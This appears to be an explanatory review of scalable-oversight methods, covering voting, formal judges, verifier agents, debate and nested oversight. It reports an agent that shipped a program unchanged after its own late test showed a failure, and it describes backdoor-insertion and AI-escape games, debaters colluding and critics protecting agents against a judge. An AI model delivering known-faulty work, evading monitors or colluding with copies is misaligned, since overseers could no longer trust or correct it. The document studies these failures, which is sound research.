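*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo et al., 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks by voting on small steps. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

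1. A model receives the general strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the new position.
2. The system discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these are signs that the model has become confused.
3. The system keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
4. The winning position goes into the next request.

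Suppose each vote is independently right with probability p and, in the worst case, all wrong votes agree. If voting on each move continues until one option leads by k votes, the chosen move is right with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ), and the chance of getting s moves in a row right is that probability to the power s. If each vote is right 99% of the time, one vote per move gives practically no chance of getting about a million moves right in a row. Requiring a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance, and a lead of four gives 99%. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

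Voting has to take place after each small step. If a model made 1,000 moves before each vote, only about one attempt in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and collecting several matching correct answers would take a very long time.

MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without separate reasoning, required the winning answer to lead by three votes, and made no errors. The votes were nearly independent. When 10,000 sampled steps were run twice, no step went wrong both times. In the full solution, though, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long or badly formatted answers removed many of these shared errors.

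The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the models didn't have to work out how to split the task. Beyond that, each model needed only the position of the disks and the previous move. The strategy allowed exactly one right move at each step, so a program could count matching votes. The researchers could also measure the error rate on sample steps before paying for a million of them.

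Some of the department's leaf questions are similar, such as whether a script drops every blank income field. The question of whether a data choice is defensible is different, because reasonable people may disagree and models may share a preference. Meyerson and colleagues say that finding a good decomposition is still an open problem. They report promising early results on multiplying long numbers when models also propose and vote on ways to split the task.

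### Turning an agent's record into facts

An agent's record can be too long for a person to read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, an independent AI evaluator, into a hack involving a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence.

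*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes reducing a record like this to small facts and leaving the logic to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once.

1. A model reads the user's instructions and lists the facts that would show whether the agent followed them.
2. A program reads numbers, dates and other structured data directly from the record. A model answers the remaining questions one at a time, seeing only the relevant part.
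3. A model writes rules for combining the facts in Dafny, a programming language that supports mathematical proofs.
4. The solver, Z3, determines whether the facts satisfy all the rules.

In the paper's example, a user asks for a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel stay starting on the day of arrival if the user flies. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. The $750 total is within budget, but the stay starts before the user arrives, so the solver rejects the booking.

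The example also shows a weakness of the method. The solver can prove that the facts satisfy the rules, but not that the rules match the instructions. The rule it receives requires only that check-in isn't before arrival, so a hotel booking that started on 18 March would pass, although the user asked for one that started on the 16th.

The researchers tested FormalJudge on records from seven agents, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge model. The table gives average accuracy across the agents.

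| Method | Safe behaviour | Following user constraints | Detecting deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the record | 59.9% | 66.2% | 65.4% |
| Model reads a well-organised record | 65.3% | 67.3% | 73.9% |
| Model writes and runs Python checks | 66.4% | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| FormalJudge | 76.2% | 74.8% | 93.7% |

In a further test on deception, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters used the method to judge agents with up to 72 billion, and was right more than 90% of the time. Ordinary model judges were right 78–85% of the time about the smallest agents but only 62–71% about the largest. This suggests that a weak judge may be able to answer small factual questions about work it couldn't assess as a whole.

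However, the correct labels came from a majority vote of three leading models, each judging every record three times. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with a panel that may be wrong. It is also unclear how much the formal proofs contribute. Once the facts of one trip are known, a short Python script could apply the same rules, so FormalJudge's lead over Python probably comes in large part from how it breaks down the questions.

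Zhou and colleagues describe the method as immune to persuasion because the solver never sees the agent's explanations. But a model still extracts some facts from the record and might be misled at that stage. The researchers trace most of the remaining errors to mistakes in splitting the instructions and extracting the facts. They also found that simple omissions were harder to detect than elaborate fabrications, which leave more traces.

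### Checking the work as well as the record

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, go further by running tests on what the agent delivered.

1. One model turns the agent's record into a list of claims and notes which claims depend on others.
2. Another model reads the task description and lists what the finished work must satisfy. It doesn't see the agent's work or its account of it, so the agent can't redefine the task.
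3. A critic looks for a case that would meet every requirement but fail the task, or the reverse. If it finds one, the system revises the list.
4. For each requirement, one model proposes a check, a second carries it out on a copy of the agent's files, and a third reviews whether the evidence is good enough.
5. An ordinary program combines the results into a verdict and saves the evidence as a certificate. A check that fails to run never counts as a pass.

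The second and third steps are meant to keep the split faithful. The system also limits how far errors spread. If a step in the agent's argument is found to be wrong, any intermediate claim that depends on it loses support, but the finished work can still pass its own checks.

The researchers tested the system on 89 command-line tasks, each with five recorded attempts by an agent. The verifier had to pick an attempt that passed the official tests. It succeeded on 80 tasks, compared with 74 for a method in which the same model scored the recorded attempts. The best published version of that method, which used a different model, succeeded on about 78. The choice mattered only on the 36 tasks where some attempts passed and others failed. Of those, the verifier succeeded on 30 and the scoring method with the same model on 24. Ties may have inflated the results, because when attempts tied for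 first place, the task counted as a success if any of them passed.

The system also helped while the agent was working. With feedback from the verifier, the agent solved 11 of 12 difficult mathematics problems instead of 8, 73 of 87 command-line tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37. But the work took about ten times as long, and the agent without a verifier didn't get equivalent extra computation. Each task also ran only once per condition.

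One certificate exposed a fault that the official tests had missed. The task was to write a fast program that finds a matrix's largest eigenvalue and a matching eigenvector, a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. The agent added a shortcut for two-by-two matrices. The program passed the official tests, which checked only one ordinary random matrix of each size. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found that the program gave a wrong answer for one with both very large and very small entries. A test that the agent ran late in its work had also revealed a failure, but the agent delivered the program unchanged.

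The verifier made three kinds of mistakes on the 36 tasks, each affecting two tasks. It accepted failed work after comparing it with files that the agent itself had produced. It rejected the only successful attempt because it read an instruction too literally. It also couldn't run the decisive checks, for example because they required another AI model. A stronger verifier model fixed some mistakes in a small follow-up, but both models still accepted a recovered database after checking it against the agent's own repair. The department would make the same mistake if it confirmed the study's figures from the agent's output files without rerunning the code on the original survey data.

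*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza et al., 2026) compared how well a lone judge, debate and many narrow investigations distinguished genuine AI safety research code from subtly altered versions. Debate gave little or no benefit over the lone judge. The narrow investigations raised AUROC by about 0.09, which was within the noise. AUROC is the probability that a method rates a random altered codebase as more suspicious than a random genuine one.

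## The four approaches compared by what the verifier can do

The right approach for the department depends on what its official can judge reliably. An official who could redo the whole study would need little help, but one who can judge only individual claims needs a way to reach a verdict from them.

### One report under all four approaches

Suppose a report makes twenty claims, and either all of them are true or exactly one is false. A verifier who reads the whole report reaches the right verdict 60% of the time in either case. A verifier who checks a single claim is right 95% of the time. Errors are independent unless stated otherwise.

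| Approach | True reports accepted | Flawed reports rejected | Verifiers' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted judge | 60% | 60% | 1 reading of the report |
| Nine voters, independent | 73% | 73% | 9 readings |
| Nine voters, error correlation 0.39 | 68% | 68% | 9 readings |
| Decomposition, one check per claim | 36% | 98% | 20 claim checks |
| Decomposition, rejected claims rechecked | 95% | 91% | About 21 or 22 claim checks |
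| Debate, critic names the false claim | 95% | 95% | 1 claim check |
| Debate, critic guesses | 95% | 9.5% | 1 claim check |
| Debate, critic protects the agent | 95% | 5% | 1 claim check |
| Debate, critic wants every report rejected | 36% | 98% | 1 claim check |

The figure for correlated voters assumes that all nine cast the same vote on 39% of reports and vote independently on the rest. Any two voters then have an error correlation of 0.39, about what Kohli measured. The majority is right 0.39 × 60% + 0.61 × 73.3% = 68% of the time.

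As in the earlier decomposition example, checking every claim once catches almost every flawed report, but it also rejects 64% of wholly true reports because small errors on individual claims add up.

One remedy is to have a second verifier recheck only the claims that the first one rejected, and to reject the report only if both reject the same claim. This adds one or two checks on average and raises the acceptance of true reports from 36% to 95%. But the two verifiers' errors have to be independent. If both always make the same mistakes, the results go back to 36% and 98%.

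In the debate, the official checks only the claim that the critic names. An honest critic names the false claim if there is one, and otherwise the claim it trusts least, so the official is right 95% of the time either way. If the critic finds the false claim with probability f, the official rejects a flawed report with probability

0.95f + 0.05(1 − f) = 0.05 + 0.9f.

A critic that can't find the flaw and picks a claim at random has f = 1/20, which gives 9.5%. A critic trying to get the report passed always names a true claim, so f = 0, and the official rejects a flawed report only by misjudging that claim. The critic has to find the false claim at least 61% of the time for debate to catch more flawed reports than the lone judge, and 76% of the time for debate to do better than nine independent voters.

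The last row of the table assumes that the official always misjudges certain claims and that the critic knows which ones. A wholly true report has a 64% chance of containing at least one such claim, and if it does, the critic names it. The error rates are then the same as if the official checked every claim once, because the critic searches all twenty claims for one that the official will reject.

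### What each approach requires

| Approach | Who must be honest | Who must be competent | Who must be independent | What breaks it | Cost of a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted judge | The judge | The judge, on the whole task | The judge from the agent | A consistent mistake that the agent can exploit | One judgement of the whole |
| Debate | The judge and one debater | The judge, on the disputed claim; the honest debater, at finding the flaw | The debaters from each other | A flaw nobody can find, colluding debaters, or a disputed claim that the judge gets wrong | Both debaters' work and, ideally, one claim check |
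| Voting | Enough voters to outvote the rest | Most voters, on the whole task, for flawed work as well as sound | The voters from each other | Shared mistakes or colluding voters | One judgement of the whole per voter |
| Decomposition | Whoever splits the task and whoever checks the parts | The splitter, at covering the whole question; the verifiers, on every part | Anyone who rechecks a part, from whoever checked it first | A missing part, or small errors that add up | One check per part |

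In debate, the honest side may be honest only because it would lose by lying. The other approaches have no built-in incentive for honesty, so the department would have to find honest verifiers or create the incentive some other way.

### As the verifier gets weaker

An official who can do the task can check a study by redoing it and comparing the results. One trusted judge is then enough, and the main problem is the time and resources this takes. The official can reduce both by redoing only a random sample. If the agent falsifies one study in five, redoing ten at random has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% chance of exposing at least one falsified study. Debate adds little here, since Elasky and colleagues found no measurable benefit when the judge could already classify solutions about as well as the critic.

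People can often check work they couldn't have done, such as a program they can test but couldn't have written. Voting is most useful in this situation, provided each voter is right well over half the time. In the example, nine independent voters match debate's 95% when each is right 75% of the time in judging the whole report. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, they reach only 87%.

Even a judge who can check the whole task may need a critic during training. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a critic kept the judge reliable for longer.

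When the verifier can judge only the parts, a lone judge and a vote on the whole are both of little use, and the choice between decomposition and debate depends largely on the number of parts. Suppose the official has a 95% chance of judging each of the 180 leaf questions behind the immigration study correctly. If the official checked each leaf once, they would accept a true study about one time in 10,000. Rechecking the rejected leaves would raise this to 64%. Debate with an able critic would still give the right answer 95% of the time, but if the critic guessed, the official would reject only 5.5% of flawed studies. Decomposition is therefore safer for small tasks, while debate has the advantage on large ones if the critic can find the flaw.

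*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) covers the case where an overseer has to judge an agent's actions one at a time. The method combines many weak overseers' concerns about each action into a penalty. Its limit on the rate of harmful actions holds only if the overseer learns after each action whether that action did harm.

All four approaches can fail when the verifier is consistently wrong about some of the parts. Suppose the official always believes a certain kind of false claim, and the report's one false claim is of that kind. An honest critic points it out, the official disagrees, and the report passes. Decomposition would still reject 62% of such reports, but it also rejects 64% of entirely true ones, so the department learns almost nothing from its verdict. Adding voters helps only if they don't share the belief.

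In comments online, Irving describes debate and amplification as ways to speed up an evaluation that would otherwise branch into every possible question. The fast version can be safe only if the full evaluation would be, and people's systematic biases can make the full evaluation unsafe whatever the debate rules are. As an example, Irving notes that many organisations plan to use scalable oversight on automated safety research, and that people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes. If every reviewer wants a scheme to work, a better protocol for combining their judgements won't remove the bias, though Irving thinks some protocols might tolerate certain kinds of systematic error.

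Dishonest verifiers do very different amounts of damage under the four approaches. A dishonest lone judge provides no protection. If one of the nine voters always votes for the wrong verdict, the majority's accuracy falls from 73% to 59%, slightly below that of a single honest judge. With two such voters it falls to 42%.

If twenty verifiers each check one randomly assigned claim and one of them approves everything, the share of flawed reports rejected falls only from 98% to 96%, because that verifier will probably get a true claim. But a verifier who rejects everything can block every report, since one rejection is enough. Debate can withstand one dishonest debater, but not a dishonest judge or two debaters who collude.

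### Ratings for the overseer and the overseen

The worked example takes each verifier's accuracy as given. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes as models become more capable. They had 14 models play games in which one side tries to get past the other's oversight, and gave each model separate ratings in each game for overseeing and for evading oversight.

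They used Elo ratings, which originated in chess. An overseer rated E_G beats an opponent rated E_H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer wins half the time against an opponent with the same rating, and about 9% of the time against one rated 400 points higher. The researchers measured general capability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

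The four games were:

- Mafia, a party game in which one player secretly belongs to the mafia. Five villagers discuss who it might be and vote to eliminate suspects, while the mafia player eliminates them one by one.
- Debate, with assigned sides and three rounds.
- Backdoor Code, in which a model alters a working program so that it fails on one chosen input but still passes its ordinary tests. The overseer gives five verdicts on whether the program has a backdoor, and the majority counts.
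- Wargames, in which one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and another plays the company's monitor. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates the events and decides at the end whether the AI escaped.

| Game | Rating of the overseen as capability rises | Rating of the overseer as capability rises | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | About flat | Rises | 51.7% |
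| Mafia | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises steeply | Rises slowly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | About flat | Rises | 9.4% |

A judge who picks a side at random wins half of the debates, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. A random overseer almost never wins the other games, so comparing the figures directly is misleading.

More capable debaters weren't noticeably better at beating the judge, while more capable judges did better, which is the more encouraging result for debate. Engels and colleagues had expected this because the two debaters work against each other. The pattern held on three of the four question sets, though each set had only 20 questions. On the fourth, neither the debaters' capability nor the judge's made much difference.

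Backdoor Code has the most worrying trend, although the cause is less alarming than the trend itself. Weaker models often failed to produce a working backdoor, and the researchers counted those failures as wins for the overseer. More capable models produced more working backdoors, but these were no more likely to escape detection than the weaker models' working backdoors. Part of the overseer's apparent success therefore came from its opponents' incompetence, which it can't rely on as models improve.

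### Overseeing a strong model in stages

The success rates in the table are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger model. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Adding stages makes each one easier but creates more points at which the process can fail.

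Suppose that the overseer has a 600-point advantage in the game when both sides are equally capable, and that each point of general capability adds one point to either side's rating. The model to oversee is 1,000 points more capable than the most capable trusted model. Overseeing it directly leaves the overseer 400 points behind in the game, with a 9% chance of success. With n equal stages, the chance is

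(1 + 10^((−600 + 1000/n)/400))⁻ⁿ.

| Stages | Chance of success at each stage | Chance that every stage succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |
| 5 | 91% | 62% |
| 10 | 95% | 58% |

Five or six stages work best here. If the overseer is instead at a disadvantage when both sides are equally capable, adding stages makes it less likely to succeed. With a 200-point disadvantage and a 400-point capability gap, the overseer succeeds 3% of the time in one stage and 0.8% in two. An overseer should therefore look for tasks that favour it when both sides are equally capable, and in which capability helps it more than the overseen.

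Engels and colleagues chose the best number of stages for each of their four games. They tested only single stages and calculated the rest from lines fitted to the ratings. The models they tested ranged from 1103 to 1377 on Chatbot Arena, a spread of 274 points, so even the 400-point gap lies outside their data. The calculation also treats the stages as independent, but a faulty model that got past one overseer would become the next overseer and might approve a successor with the same fault.

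A developer would also have to repeat the process for later systems. At debate's estimated success rate of 51.7%, two complete chains in a row would both succeed about 27% of the time (0.517²).

These games differ greatly from judging an agent's work. The researchers told the models to deceive, so the results measure how well a model follows that instruction, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might behave differently. In Wargames, escaping means persuading a narrator that a fictional plan worked. The backdoors were often obvious to people and fitted in a single file. Debate and Backdoor Code come closest to the department's problem because the overseer judges a claim or finished work, but neither involves anything as open-ended as deciding whether a study's data choices are defensible. The relative slopes are probably more informative than the success rates, but both come from models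 weaker than today's.

### Yudkowsky and Irving on debaters who far exceed the judge

Engels and colleagues assumed that the debaters really oppose each other, but noted that advanced debaters might collude against the judge. Whether debate could work with superhuman debaters depends heavily on whether they really oppose each other.

In August 2026, Irving discussed scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. They began by taking turns stating beliefs they thought the other would reject, and the listener raised a hand higher to show stronger disagreement. Yudkowsky opened by saying that current human institutions, or anything close to them, cannot align superintelligent AI, and Irving signalled strong disagreement (*Transcript*, gustaf, 2026).

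Yudkowsky gave reasons to doubt schemes like debate in an earlier essay, *AGI Ruin* (2022). One is that setting AIs against each other stops working once they are intelligent enough to coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, since they could then behave as a single agent. Another is that people make systematic errors when they rate an AI's work, so a system that learns to get high ratings learns to exploit those errors.

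Irving explained the case for an equally capable opponent in June 2026, in an interview with Reed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. His example was Lyndon Johnson, who as majority leader of the US Senate could decide when to call a vote. He would watch senators leave the chamber and call the vote when the balance of those still present favoured him. Irving blames a badly designed game in which nobody of equal skill was working against Johnson. A second Johnson could have told everyone what the first was doing. The other senators would then have seen that it was unfair and changed the rule, without needing to be as clever as either Johnson.

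In debate, the judge can be far weaker than the debaters as long as the debaters are well matched. Irving wants the debaters to be the same model or very similar ones, and wants the critic to know what the proposer knows, so the critic should be able to see the proposer's reasoning or the context behind it.

Yudkowsky's argument about coordination is a problem for this plan because two copies of one model, though the best matched opponents available, may also find it easiest to predict each other and cooperate. In the worked example, the official rejects 95% of flawed reports when the critic names the false claim but only 5% when it protects the agent, even though the critic is equally capable in both cases.

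The zero-sum reward is meant to prevent this, but it only gives the critic a reason to speak up if the critic cares about winning. A model that learned some other goal in training might accept a lower reward to help its copy. The disagreement is therefore partly about what training produces. Irving's case requires training to make the debaters real opponents, while Yudkowsky's argument implies that sufficiently capable debaters may still cooperate.

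They also seem to differ on how far explanation can make up for a judge's weakness. Once somebody pointed out Johnson's trick, people could understand it in a sentence. A flaw in a superhuman argument might not have such a short explanation, or it might depend on the kind of claim that people get wrong. Obfuscated arguments raise the same problem, and Irving thinks most oversight experiments since the original work on them have been too small to detect it.

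Irving doesn't claim that debate is ready for superintelligence. In the interview with Reed, Irving said that AI companies' current mix of character training, scalable oversight and monitoring could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. Irving expects a "phase shift" when models pass human level, and all the available data come from before it. As a warning about generalisation, Irving described a DeepMind model from around 2022 that avoided racist statements when answering factual questions. After the team trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions acceptably but would readily write racist poems.

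Researchers can currently run debates only with models that haven't reached that shift, so the results can't show whether much more capable copies would expose each other or collude. Resolution, a research organisation Irving co-founded in 2026, plans to study such questions with mathematical models and scaled-down experiments that reproduce the problems expected above human level.
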